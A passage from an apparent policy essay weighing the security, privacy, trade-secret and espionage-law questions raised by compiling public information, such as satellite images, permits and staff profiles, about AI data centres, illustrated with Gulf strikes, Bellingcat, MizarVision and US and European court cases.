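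Reason magazine's *Fiber Con* (2003) defended Gorman's research with the advice "Think redundancy, not secrecy." The Gulf strikes suggest that redundancy has limits. Amazon divides each region into at least three zones so that the others can take over if one fails, but the Emirates region lost two of its three at once. Redundancy may be even harder for a company training a very large model, because so many of its chips are in one place and it may have no spare site of the same size. A site that gives off hundreds of megawatts of heat is also hard to hide.

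### Labelled bases and tagged aircraft

A study of military bases provides more evidence about what compilation adds. On 5 November 2026, Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, published a study of American bases in the Middle East that Iran had attacked. The study, as quoted by Crowe (2026) in *Online Maps Reveal Sensitive Information on U.S. Military Bases*, found dozens of labels on Google Maps and similar services for headquarters, living quarters, gyms and fuel points. Photographs and reviews showed what the buildings were for and sometimes when people used them.

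Sebastian Vandermeersch, who led the investigation, said in The World's *How Google Maps leaves US service members exposed* (2026) that such details help an attacker work out a "pattern of life", or where people are likely to be at a given time. Many of the reviewers were soldiers. According to The Insider's *Google Maps раскрывает расположение штабов и казарм американских военных баз*, Bellingcat also matched a building labelled as the headquarters of Camp Buehring in Kuwait with an image of its ruins that an Iranian news agency had published.

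Bellingcat does not claim that Iran used Google Maps to aim its missiles. Vandermeersch said that Iran drew on several kinds of intelligence, and agreed that Iran had hit a communications centre that no public map labelled. The match at Camp Buehring shows that the label was accurate and that Iran hit the building, but Iran could have learned what the building was from a contractor or a spy.

The Los Angeles Times' *How Iran used data from social media, fitness apps and satellites* (2026) reports, citing security experts and the US military, that Iran harvested data from social media, fitness apps and advertising to plan strikes. But the official statement it quotes, from the US military command for the Middle East, refers only to the "potential" for adversaries to exploit commercial location data. The article also says information from online maps was likely useful to Iran, which makes it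 plausible but unproven that labelled maps helped.

The evidence is stronger for MizarVision, a Chinese company that owned no satellites. It bought commercial images, used AI to label the aircraft and equipment in them, and posted the results on social media. Its posts showed F-22 fighters at an Israeli base and surveillance aircraft in Saudi Arabia. Iran later attacked several of the sites shown in the posts, according to FlightGlobal's *Chinese intelligence company tracking US military assets during Iran operations*. That sequence alone is weak evidence that Iran used the posts, because large air bases were obvious targets. In early March, Zee News' *Is China aiding Iran’s offensive against the US with intelligence inputs?* found no verified evidence that Iran relied on them.

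A month later, the US Defense Intelligence Agency took the firmer view that Iranian forces were using MizarVision's images to refine their targeting, according to an ABC News report of 5 April cited in Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases*. Officials said the images became more valuable once the company had combined and labelled them, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. In May the State Department sanctioned MizarVision, which its *Fact Sheet* describes as a company that "published open-source images" of American military activity.

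MizarVision is the best-supported case of a public compilation helping an attacker, but the evidence behind the intelligence assessment isn't public. It is also hard to separate the effect of MizarVision's posts from that of Iran's other sources. The State Department's list included The Earth Eye, a company accused of supplying images directly to Iran. Sunil (2026) reports in *Chinese satellite intel linked to Iranian strikes that killed three American soldiers* that the United States had linked Chinese imagery to that strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly used Russian satellites to target US bases in Middle East* covers similar claims about Russia. Some satellite companies withheld images of the region, but Iran published satellite evidence of its own (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

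The comparison with AI sites is also imperfect. Aircraft can leave within hours, so a recent label is valuable to an attacker. A data centre stays in place for decades, so an attacker can spend months looking for it. MizarVision's speed would matter much less for data centres, though its labels might still help an attacker choose between buildings.

### Threats inside the United States

Violent individuals in the United States can reach a data centre by car. In December 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, part of the Philadelphia police, warned other law enforcement agencies that extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres. The Intercept later published the bulletin. The Philadelphia Inquirer described its contents in *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media* but could not independently verify the document.

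The analysts expressed "medium confidence" that regional data centres could face physical or cyber threats, but had no specific information about plans to attack a particular site. They cited news articles, a journal article and Department of Homeland Security reports based on open sources, and had seen posts about burning down data centres or visiting them with explosives. The newspaper's account of the bulletin doesn't mention anyone using a database of data centres.

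The bulletin also covered legal behaviour. It warned of protests and "more disruptive First Amendment activity" alongside vandalism, and mentioned criticism of data centres' environmental harm. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, called it an attempt to demonise community opposition. A police spokesman replied that such assessments do not treat lawful speech as a crime. Hetznecker's concern seems justified, because a warning that groups arson threats with protests can lead officers to see ordinary opponents as suspects. The police had themselves compiled public signals about people's opinions and sent the result to other agencies.

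The American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have launched homemade explosives at generators and other equipment outside data centres. In Indianapolis, Bloomberg Government reported, someone shot at the home of an official who had backed a data centre. Neither report says that the attackers used a public compilation. The Indianapolis official's support for the local project was already public, and a national table of computing capacity would have been of little use to the attacker.

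The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insiders caused five times as many breaches as outsiders. Restricting compilations of public signals would not reduce this threat, because company insiders have little need for them. A technician with a key card, for example, already knows where the power equipment is.

### What openness does for security

Withholding information can also harm security. In June 2026 BBC Verify used satellite images and videos to show that Iranian strikes had damaged 20 American military sites. *Iranian attacks damaged 20 US military sites since war began* (Dincel, 2026) reports that analysts believed the damage was more extensive than American officials had publicly acknowledged. Legislators need to know the extent of such damage when they decide whether to continue a war. Iran could also have used the images to check what it had hit, but it reportedly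 had its own satellite for this, so publishing them probably did little additional harm.

Estimates of computing capacity could correct false beliefs in a similar way. If American officials believed that Huawei's campus at Horinger matched the largest American sites, they might press companies to skip safety tests to stay ahead. Epoch's much lower estimate gives them a reason not to. Intelligence agencies may have better figures, but they can't easily show them to voters or most company staff.

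This benefit is harder to demonstrate than the damage at a military base, because governments rarely say which estimate changed their minds. A public estimate can also mislead. Epoch probably misses some Chinese sites, so a low total might make officials complacent. Even an accurate figure could intensify a race if it showed a rival catching up. Still, publishing the method lets other analysts check it for mistakes, which they can't do with a rumour or a classified briefing.

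Nearby residents benefit more immediately from public information. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed that xAI had more gas turbines than it had permission for, and the company began removing the extra ones after complaints. RAND likewise noted that people who live or work near chemical plants and gas pipelines need to know where those sites are. *Government Web Secrecy Doesn't Provide Security* (Moulton, 2004) used RAND's study to criticise agencies for treating information as a threat and ignoring its benefits. RAND included those benefits in its own test but found no accepted, in-depth study of their value.

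Disclosure can also lead owners to fix weaknesses. After Gorman's presentation, the finance executives decided to simulate a combined cyber and bomb attack to see how it would affect their systems. Michael Vatis, the first director of the US government's National Infrastructure Protection Center, doubted that hiding weaknesses would work for long, but he also noted the danger between revealing a weakness and repairing it. A fibre company might need months to lay a second cable, and a data centre could wait years for another grid connection. These delays are a good reason to tell the owner first and withhold the details until the repair is done.

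### How much detail, and for whom?

Whether a compilation does more harm than good depends on who reads it and how much detail it contains. The table gives rough judgements for a site that is already visible from a public road.

| Detail published | What a hostile state gains | What a violent individual gains | What a rival company gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region and total capacity | Little, since it can make its own estimate | Little, since no building is identified | A view of how fast a competitor is growing |
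| Address, tenant and opening date | Some saved work, and possibly a new target if the tenant was hidden | A place to go, though local news may already have named it | A clue to when a competitor will have more chips |
| Equipment layout and shared dependencies | A lot if they reveal a weakness that images don't show | A lot, since an individual can damage outdoor equipment but not a whole building | Some insight into the site's design |

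Rival companies mostly pose a commercial risk. They could plan a product launch around a competitor's next data centre, but they have little reason to attack it. A rival may already have bought SemiAnalysis's data, so a free database would help smaller competitors more than large ones.

Most of the public benefit comes from the less dangerous details. Someone comparing American and Chinese capacity needs a total for each country, not a record of which transformer feeds which building. Residents need the address, emissions and electricity demand, most of which they can get from permits. A compiler could publish the totals and the local details but leave out a map of shared weak points, with little loss to either group.

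Leaving out equipment entirely would be a greater loss, because the equipment is the evidence for the estimate. Epoch's first figure for Microsoft's Fairwater site was too high. An outsider who saw only that figure might have suspected the error, but would have needed to see the cooling units in the image to find its cause.

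## Does compilation invade privacy or expose trade secrets?

The people who work in a data centre have personal privacy, but the data centre itself does not. In FCC v. AT&T (2011), a trade association had asked a federal agency for documents about AT&T, and the company tried to block their release under the "personal privacy" exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a corporation has no personal privacy under that exemption. A company can still have trade secrets, meaning valuable information that it takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. Someone who publishes a site's capacity alongside the names of its engineers therefore has to deal with both trade secret law and privacy law, which have little in common.

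### Scattered records and a single file

A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the criminal record, or rap sheet, of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. They wanted only the entries that were already matters of public record. The FBI, which kept rap sheets on more than 24 million people, refused, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the refusal in Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee (1989).

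The journalists argued that Medico had little privacy left to lose, because arrests and convictions usually appear in court files. The Court replied that finding those files could require searching courthouses, archives and police stations across the country, whereas a rap sheet puts everything in one place. It adopted the government's term "practical obscurity" for the protection that this difficulty gives people. The justices noted that the government had spent money compiling rap sheets, which suggested that the facts weren't freely available otherwise. They also pointed out that 47 states restricted access to criminal-history summaries, even though the individual events were public.

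The Court weighed this privacy interest against FOIA's purpose of letting people see what their government is doing. Medico's arrests would have shown nothing about the government's conduct. The Court concluded that the FBI could refuse every such request for a private citizen's rap sheet without weighing each case. Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but thought the rule too rigid, because a rap sheet might show that a candidate for Congress had a recent conviction for tax fraud.

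The Court's reasoning fits a database of engineers' careers quite well. One engineer's move may appear on a professional profile, another's in a conference programme and a third's in a local newspaper. Together, these could show who left which laboratory for which site, and when. But the decision concerns what a federal agency must release, and a footnote separates that question from whether a person can sue for invasion of privacy. A researcher who visits all the courthouses herself breaks no rule in Reporters Committee. The decision doesn't help the owner of a data centre either, because AT&T relied on the same exemption unsuccessfully.

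### Following a person for weeks

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a case in which police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's Jeep without a valid warrant and followed it for four weeks. All nine justices found that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The majority based its opinion on the physical act of attaching the device. Five justices, in two separate opinions, also objected to the length of the tracking. Welty, in *The Supreme Court on GPS Tracking*, quotes Justice Alito, who accepted "relatively short-term monitoring" on public streets but objected to longer tracking in most investigations.

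Justice Sotomayor wrote that she would ask whether people expect the government to record and combine their movements in a way that reveals their politics, religion and sexual habits. *What's the Status of the Mosaic Theory After Jones?* (2012), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, calls this the mosaic theory and describes it as revolutionary. Governments make the same argument when they withhold documents, but here a citizen uses it against the government.

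The difficulty is deciding how much information makes a mosaic. The majority in Jones asked, without getting a good answer, why four weeks was clearly too long and whether police could follow a suspected seller of stolen electronics for two days or a suspected terrorist for six months.

In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that police needed a warrant for a suspect's mobile phone records, which showed roughly where he had been, according to SCOTUSblog's *Carpenter v. United States*. The Court described such records as "detailed, encyclopedic, and effortlessly compiled". The suspect had shared his location with the phone company and had often been in public places, but the Court held that people keep some protection when they go out in public, as American Constitution Society's *Carpenter Fails to Cabin Katz as Miller Grinds to a Halt* reports.

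In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended this protection to very short periods in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained data from Google on phones near the bank. Google logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. The Court rejected the government's argument that two hours of data was too little to reveal much about anyone's life, because even one trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally can be private. It added that the amount of information police obtain doesn't determine whether they have carried out a search.

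Chatrie makes the mosaic theory less important for phone data, since a suspect no longer has to show that the police collected enough pieces to form a picture. But the Court was still worried about compilation, objecting that officials could pick any two hours from a database that constantly recorded people's movements.

Jones, Carpenter and Chatrie bind governments because the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches. The Supreme Court held in Burdeau v. McDowell (1921) that the amendment doesn't apply to private people acting on their own. If a researcher buys phone location data and finds that several devices travel regularly between an AI company's headquarters and the Abilene campus, she may have violated a contract or another law, but not the Fourth Amendment. If the FBI asked her to do it, however, a court could treat her as a government agent and apply the amendment.

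These decisions also protect people's movements, which most compilations about AI do not record. Commercial satellite images may show cars parked outside a data centre, but they are too coarse to show a number plate or a face.

### When the government buys the compilation

American agencies often buy data that they would need a warrant to demand. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) explains that the agencies interpret Carpenter as applying only when the government forces a company to hand over records. US Special Operations Command reportedly bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day.

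The agencies can point out that a purchase compels nobody and that foreign governments or advertisers could buy the same data. This argument is much stronger for a satellite image of a data centre than for a record of a person's movements. In Carpenter, the Court protected phone location records because of what they reveal and because people can hardly avoid creating them, and both reasons still apply when a broker sells the records. But Chatrie concerned a demand backed by a warrant, so it didn't settle whether agencies may buy such data without one.

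Congress hasn't settled the question either. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It passed the House in 2024, but the Senate didn't take it up, and similar bills are pending. A 2024 government framework calls for extra care with "sensitive" commercial data, but each agency decides which data are sensitive. Just Security points out that the framework doesn't list location data as sensitive.

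The dispute has also reached the AI companies. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to remove the restriction, arguing that the law already bans such surveillance, but it doesn't count buying commercial data as surveillance. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to exclude it from defence contracts, and Anthropic sued. Anthropic's chief executive warned that AI could turn scattered, harmless data into a full picture of anyone's life. The Court feared roughly the same thing in Reporters Committee, though the rap sheets in that case took government clerks years to compile.

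Other rules on what agencies do with public information are fairly loose. Ford, Halper and McFeely (2022), in *Using Publicly Available Information in American “Whole-of-Nation” Strategic Competition*, examined the Privacy Act, the rules of individual agencies and the rules for intelligence work. They found that these are inconsistent but that none completely prevents the government from combining public data. They want the government to combine more of it, for example to find weak points in supply chains, and suggest that a non-profit body query outside databases on the government's behalf instead of building one large database. That would reduce the damage from a leak, though officials could still learn a lot about a person by requesting many small queries.

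Under current American practice, an intelligence agency could buy a list of AI engineers from a private compiler without a warrant, so the main safeguard may be the compiler's decision whether to sell.

### Europe protects personal data that are already public

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, including information on a public web page. The exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves lifts only the extra ban on using sensitive data, such as a person's religion, health or trade union membership. A compiler who copies an engineer's job title from a public profile still needs a legal basis for using it.

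Few compilers could ask every engineer for consent, so most would rely on "legitimate interests". The interest, such as research or business intelligence, must be lawful, the use of the data must be necessary for it, and the engineer's interests and rights must not outweigh it. Necessity is likely to be the hardest condition to meet. For example, someone who wants to know whether a laboratory is expanding its data centre staff can count job advertisements, and doesn't need engineers' names if the count answers the question.

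The balance between the two sides' interests depends partly on what people reasonably expect. An engineer who posts her career history online expects recruiters to read it, but she probably doesn't expect a stranger to record each change, link it to a particular building and sell the result to her employer's competitors.

The compiler normally has to tell people within a month that it has their data, where the data came from and how it will use the data. People can then object. The compiler can skip these notices if sending them would take disproportionate effort, particularly for research, but regulators don't always accept this argument. Bisnode, a business information company, compiled records on millions of self-employed people from Polish public registers. It emailed those whose addresses it had and put a notice on its website for the rest, because letters would have been too expensive.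 Poland's data protection authority fined it about €220,000 in 2019. A Warsaw court later told the authority to reconsider the fine but agreed that Bisnode should have informed the people who were still in business.

A Finnish case shows how far European law can go in restricting the compilation of public facts. Finland lets anyone look up what other people earn and pay in tax. A company called Satakunnan Markkinapörssi collected these figures for about 1.2 million people, and its sister company sent them out by text message. The Finnish authorities banned publication on this scale. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found that the ban did not violate the companies' freedom of expression, even though every figure was public. The judges thought bulk publication of raw data contributed little to public debate.

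That reasoning would be much weaker against a newspaper that named the head of a secret data centre project. The GDPR requires member states to make exceptions for journalism and academic work where needed to protect free expression. These exceptions vary by country, so a database that is lawful for a journalist in one place may be unlawful for a commercial data broker in another.

The regulation can also apply to an American compiler that monitors the behaviour of people in the EU. Recording every career move of 40 engineers in Paris might well count as monitoring, but estimating the power capacity of the building they work in would not, because that isn't information about an identifiable person.

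A team-level count avoids most of these problems. "Fourteen advertisements for data centre technicians in Ulanqab this quarter" names nobody, and it gives an analyst nearly all of what hiring data can reveal about a site. But a small count may identify someone as clearly as her name would, for example if a company hires only one expert in liquid cooling in a town of 3,000 people. Statistical agencies merge or hide small groups to prevent this, and a compiler could similarly publish figures for a region instead of a town.

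Deleting names may not be enough. Just Security cites studies in which AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some people from interviews with personal details removed. A record such as "senior engineer, left Google in March, joined a site in Iowa in April" would probably be easier to match than an interview.

### Scraping and the terms of the website

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. California's privacy law excludes much of the information that people make public themselves, so an engineer there usually can't use the law against someone who copies her public profile. Website operators have therefore brought many of the American cases, and the best known concerned public profiles.

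A company called hiQ automatically copied public LinkedIn profiles in bulk and sold employers predictions of which staff might leave. In 2017 LinkedIn demanded that it stop, relying partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. In hiQ v. LinkedIn, a federal appeals court in California twice sided with hiQ at an early stage of the case, most recently in 2022. The court thought the hacking law probably didn't apply to pages that anyone could open without a password. It also found little evidence that people who made their profiles public expected them to stay private.

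hiQ lost in the end, although people often cite the case as having made scraping legal. Later in 2022, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, which prohibited scraping and fake accounts. hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site. Its early victory limits the use of a criminal hacking law against scrapers, but doesn't give anyone a right to scrape.

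A compiler who never logs in has a better defence against a contract claim. In Meta v. Bright Data (2024), a federal judge in California held that Meta's terms for Facebook and Instagram did not prohibit a company from scraping public pages while logged out. Another judge there ruled later that year that federal copyright law displaced some of X's claims over the scraping of its users' posts. Neither decision stops a website from writing stricter terms, and most public permits and satellite image archives have their own terms.

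Another scraping case, Compulife v. Newman, concerned trade secrets. Compulife ran a website where anyone could get a life insurance quote. A hacker working for its competitors used a program to collect more than 43 million quotes within days, which no person could have done by hand. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that taking enough public quotes could amount to taking the secret database behind them, and in 2024 it upheld a finding that the competitors had used improper means.

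Compulife is the scraping decision that should worry compilers most, though it has limits. The competitors in that case had copied much of a database that Compulife had built and kept secret. Epoch AI builds its own database rather than copying a secret one from a data centre owner.

### Photographs from above

In 1969, two photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, took 16 aerial pictures of a plant that DuPont was building in Beaumont, Texas. They refused to name their client. DuPont said it had developed a secret way to make methanol, and that an expert could work out the process from photographs taken before the roof was on.

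In duPont v. Christopher (1970), photographers who had taken pictures of an unfinished DuPont plant from the air argued that they had flown in public airspace, hadn't trespassed and hadn't broken any promise to DuPont. A federal appeals court applying Texas law held that a person can use improper means to learn a trade secret without committing any other wrong. The court thought it unreasonable to make DuPont put an expensive temporary roof over the plant to defeat what it called "a school boy's trick". It decided only that the suit could go ahead, so DuPont still had to prove its case at trial.

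Sixteen years later, in Dow Chemical v. United States (1986), the Supreme Court reached what looks like the opposite result. Dow guarded its plant in Midland, Michigan, closely and investigated low-flying aircraft. After Dow refused a second inspection by the Environmental Protection Agency, the agency hired a commercial photographer to photograph the plant from the air without a warrant. The Court ruled 5–4 that the photographs were not a search under the Fourth Amendment.

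The justices in Dow explained why the two decisions are compatible. Trade secret law protects a company against unfair competition, while the Fourth Amendment protects it against unreasonable government searches. The EPA wanted the photographs to enforce pollution rules, not to compete with Dow, so it was irrelevant whether a competitor could lawfully have taken them.

### Is a satellite image an improper means?

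Dow is easier to apply to a satellite image of a data centre. If a US agency buys an ordinary commercial image of the site's cooling equipment, a court would probably find no search. The justices in Dow did suggest that the government might need a warrant to watch private property with advanced equipment "not generally available to the public", such as satellites. Anyone can now buy satellite images cheaply, so that example is out of date, but the warning might still apply to a secret military satellite or a very sensitive thermal camera. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that police needed a warrant to measure heat coming from a home, but a data centre isn't a home, and Dow gave industrial sites less protection.

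Applying duPont to a private compiler takes more steps. First, the owner must have a secret. The number of chillers isn't one, because anyone who buys an image can count them. The exact number of chips inside might be, if the owner has kept it confidential and competitors would benefit from knowing it. An estimate of the chip count differs from the exact number because the analyst works it out from equipment visible outside, and it may be far off.

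The owner must then show misappropriation, which usually means that someone obtained the secret by improper means or breached a duty of confidence. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 defines improper means to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and "espionage through electronic or other means". It excludes reverse engineering, independent derivation and "any other lawful means of acquisition". Buying a licensed image and basing a calculation on the number of fans both seem to fall within that exclusion.

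The owner could argue that satellite photography is espionage under the federal definition, but would have to overcome that definition's express exclusion of lawful means, which the court in duPont didn't have to consider. The federal act leaves state trade secret law in place, however, and almost every state has adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. The official commentary on that model law cites duPont and gives a flight over a competitor's unfinished plant as an example of improper means. An owner with a good case on these facts would therefore probably sue under state law as well.

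The table shows how the law applies to four images of the same data centre. The judgements in the last column are rough because no published decision seems to have dealt with a commercial satellite image of a data centre.

| Image | Closest precedent | Risk under trade secret law |
|---|---|---|
| Archive image of finished cooling equipment, bought by a researcher | Dow's remarks on equipment available to the public | Very low |
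| New image of finished cooling equipment, ordered by a competitor | duPont, but with no secret exposed | Low |
| New image of an unfinished hall with an unusual cooling layout, ordered by a competitor | duPont | Real under state law, lower under federal law |
| Interior photograph by an employee who had promised secrecy | Ordinary breach of confidence | High |

An owner has the strongest case when an image shows the building before the roof is on. Even then, a satellite image wouldn't show the chips, because workers install servers after enclosing the building. The best commercial satellite images show details about 30 centimetres across, which is enough to make out large pipes but not the design of a circuit board.

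It is uncertain whether owners must now expect satellite photography. The court in duPont protected companies from spying that they couldn't reasonably have foreseen or prevented. A company that builds a data centre today knows that satellites will photograph it repeatedly, which weakens any claim of surprise. But covering a site of several hundred hectares would cost far more than covering DuPont's plant, which strengthens the court's point about cost. A judge could reasonably rule either way on a genuine secret, but an owner would have little argument for protecting a row of chillers that will stand in the open for decades.

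Outside the United States, the answer may depend on similar questions. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive lets people learn a secret by observing a publicly available object, but forbids acquiring one in ways "contrary to honest commercial practices". The permission seems to cover observing an outdoor cooling tower, but it doesn't cover bribing a technician.

Conversations with employees create far more legal risk than photographs do. A compiler who persuades a technician to break a confidentiality agreement and reveal a chip count has used improper means, even if the number later matches an estimate from satellite images. Someone who publishes a leaked figure may also be liable if she had reason to know that the source had broken such an agreement, although free speech protections can help journalists. Recording the source of each figure is therefore important. Companies also claim commercial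 confidentiality when regulators ask about their energy use, but that claim concerns what officials may release, not how outsiders make estimates.

### A dataset with three columns

A compiler might make a dataset of new data centres that includes a site in a small town. The row for that site lists its capacity as 150,000 H100e, estimated from chillers in a satellite image, and names an AI laboratory as the tenant, based on a tax filing. It also lists nine engineers who recently moved to the area, with their former employers, taken from public professional profiles.

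The capacity and tenant columns both raise a trade secret question. The compiler has a good answer on capacity because she estimated the figure from visible equipment. The tenant's name isn't a secret because it appears in a public filing, even though the laboratory may have tried to hide its identity behind a shell company and a competitor might value the information. If she had learned the name from a leaked lease, she could face a trade secret claim.

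The nine names raise no trade secret question unless they came from something like a confidential staff list. If the site is in Germany, the names are personal data, so the compiler needs a legitimate interest, must normally inform all nine people and must handle their objections. If the site is in Iowa, her main concern is probably the terms of the website she copied the names from. In either case, she should ask whether the dataset needs the names.

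Combining the columns changes the answer for the names but hardly affects the other two, and the chillers are no more secret than they were before. A profile listing someone's job as "data centre engineer" reveals little. Combined with a particular building, its tenant and its capacity, it identifies someone who may have access to one of the world's largest AI sites. That could expose her to pressure from a foreign intelligence service or threats from a violent opponent of AI. A European regulator would weigh those risks against the compiler's interest.

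The compiler may also have used the names to identify the tenant, for example because all nine engineers had worked for the same laboratory. Leaving the names out of the published dataset would then protect the engineers from readers, but she would still have processed personal data under the GDPR. She could delete the profiles after checking them and publish "nine recent hires, most from one laboratory" as her evidence. If she had found only one engineer, even a description without a name could identify him, and it would be safer to write that the attribution rests partly on staff records.

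## When has the law treated a compilation of public facts as secret?

Edmund Heine, a German-born American who had managed car plants for Ford, spent the summer of 1940 compiling reports on the American aircraft industry. He read magazines, newspapers, technical handbooks and catalogues, wrote to manufacturers, talked to one or two factory employees and questioned attendants at the World's Fair in New York. His reports covered the types and numbers of aircraft that companies were building or planned to build, the location and capacity of their factories, and how many people worked there. Epoch AI publishes similar facts about data centres, but Heine sent his reports to Volkswagen in Germany through addresses in New York and Lima, Peru, apparently to escape detection.

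A jury convicted him of conspiring to send defence information abroad and of conspiring to act for a foreign government without registering as its agent. His appeal, decided in November 1945, is probably still the closest American precedent for someone who compiles public facts about a strategic industry.

### Heine's reports on aircraft factories

The Espionage Act of 1917 set a maximum of 20 years in prison for sending "information relating to the national defense" to a foreign government or citizen. The sender had to intend, or have reason to believe, that it would injure the United States or help another country. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), Judge Learned Hand worried that the law covered help to friendly countries as well as enemies. Steel production, harvests and medical schools all matter in a modern war. If "national defense" included them, an American could commit a crime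 by sending a French citizen a railway map.

A narrower reading would cover only things made for war, such as bombers and forts, and supplies already collected for the armed forces. It would still have covered part of Heine's reports, which included military aircraft, but Hand found no crime. People could pass on what the army and navy had published, and he saw no sensible difference between those facts and facts that the services had never tried to withhold. An army that lets anyone visit a bomber factory has consented to visitors sharing what they see there. Heine could also lawfully send abroad any material he could lawfully have published in the United States.

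Heine had also sorted and condensed the material, which made it more useful to Germany than unsorted magazines. Hand held that the law was aimed at the content of the information, "not at the act of making it more readily available for use". A foreign government could already get the facts, so saving it some work was not the "advantage" Congress had in mind.

That argument is most convincing when a compilation only saves labour, and less so when it reveals something that none of the sources contained, like the shared telecommunications cable that Sean Gorman found from public records. A foreign government with access to the same documents might never have noticed the cable. Hand's broader rule, that people may send abroad whatever they may publish at home, would still seem to protect such a discovery.

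Heine lost on the other count. Volkswagen had never made aircraft and had no obvious reason to want a full survey of American production, so the jury could infer that he was working for the German state. Hand thought only a simpleton could have missed the signs. Heine had already served his sentence on this count by the time of the appeal. The following year, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

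The same reports therefore could not support a conviction for espionage but helped to support one for being an unregistered agent. American law today requires most people who act in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control to notify the Attorney General, and failing to do so is punishable by up to ten years in prison. An analyst who estimates the capacity of American data centres on a foreign ministry's orders could break that law using only permits and satellite images.

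### Secret files and "closely held" information

Four years before Heine's appeal, the Supreme Court had upheld two espionage convictions in Gorin v. United States (1941). Mihail Gorin, a Soviet agent, had paid Hafis Salich, a civilian investigator for US Naval Intelligence in California, for the contents of more than fifty reports. Most dealt with the movements of Japanese officials and private citizens on the west coast, and some mentioned fishing boats suspected of spying.

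Anyone standing on a dock could have seen some of those people and boats, but the reports also revealed that the Navy had recorded them, which mattered more than the facts about each boat. Justice Reed, writing for the Court, pointed out that the reports gave a detailed picture of American counter-espionage, drawn from the Navy's own files. A foreign government could use them to warn the people under surveillance or to judge how good the Navy was at catching spies.

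Reed accepted a broad definition of national defence that included "related activities of national preparedness", which could easily be stretched to cover AI data centres. He also held that the act required bad faith. Where there was "no occasion for secrecy", as with reports published by Congress or the military, a sender could hardly intend to give a foreign government an advantage in the sense the law meant. Hand relied on this passage to reconcile the two cases, since Gorin had bought the contents of guarded files and Heine had read openly available material.

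Later courts built on this reasoning to require the government to prove that it had "closely held" the information. Officials still can't leak a document just because outsiders have guessed its contents. In United States v. Squillacote (2000), a Pentagon lawyer had passed documents to an undercover FBI agent and argued that much of their content was already public. A federal appeals court upheld her conviction, partly because a government's own estimates have a significance that outsiders' estimates lack. For example, Epoch AI may publish its estimate of a military data centre's capacity, but an official with access to the real figure could commit a crime by confirming the estimate.

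The requirement may also be weaker than it sounds. *Ruling Implies That Espionage Act Could Cover Unclassified Info*, a post from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the case of Dongfan Chung, an engineer convicted of economic espionage for China. In 2011 a federal appeals court approved the use of a harsher sentencing guideline for gathering "national defense information", although none of Chung's material, which concerned aircraft and rockets, was classified or came from the government. His lawyer, John Cline, warned that prosecutors could use the same reasoning to bring Espionage Act cases over unclassified company information, but the court refused to reconsider.

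Cline's concern was reasonable, but the decision interpreted a sentencing guideline, and the court described the material as non-public. The decision could matter to an analyst who obtains a data centre's confidential blueprints from a contractor, but it would matter much less to one who counts cooling fans in a commercial photograph.

The statutes themselves are hard to interpret. Edgar and Schmidt (1973) set out to study what the Constitution allowed Congress to punish, but most of their article, *The Espionage Statutes and Publication of Defense Information*, is spent trying to work out what existing law already punished. They called the legislation "in many respects incomprehensible". Congress has left its core wording largely unchanged since then, so anyone compiling public facts has to rely mainly on court decisions such as Heine, which formally binds only the federal courts in New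 York, Connecticut and Vermont.

### Spy stations in the telephone directory

In 1979 two researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Nils Petter Gleditsch of Norway and Owen Wilkes of New Zealand, published a report on electronic intelligence stations in Norway. The United States paid for the stations, which intercepted Soviet signals. Norwegians mostly ran them, because Norway's policy barred foreign bases on its soil in peacetime.

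The stations were easy to find. Wilkes told a reporter that the telephone directory listed them as "defense radio posts", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Norway nets its own spies* (1981). Trade union records also helped, because all defence workers belonged to a union. If fifty union members lived in a remote fishing village, there was probably a station nearby. The Norwegian government had financed the research.

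In *A Social Democratic Peace*, Gleditsch gave the historian Hilde Henriksen Waage more details of the method. He and Wilkes worked backwards through the national telephone company's collection of old directories to find when each station had opened. They looked at the sites from public places, then compared what they saw with technical journals, military handbooks and records of hearings in the US Congress. From this, they suggested what each station did. They thought one was used to listen to the radio traffic of foreign embassies in Norway.

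Gleditsch and Wilkes had borrowed the method from Ivar Johansen, a peace activist who was on trial with several others for mapping intelligence stations from telephone books and the number of votes cast in union ballots. Johansen's lawyers called Gleditsch as a witness, and he and Wilkes wrote their report to show that such information could not be secret, since anyone could find it. The authorities disagreed and charged Gleditsch and Wilkes too.

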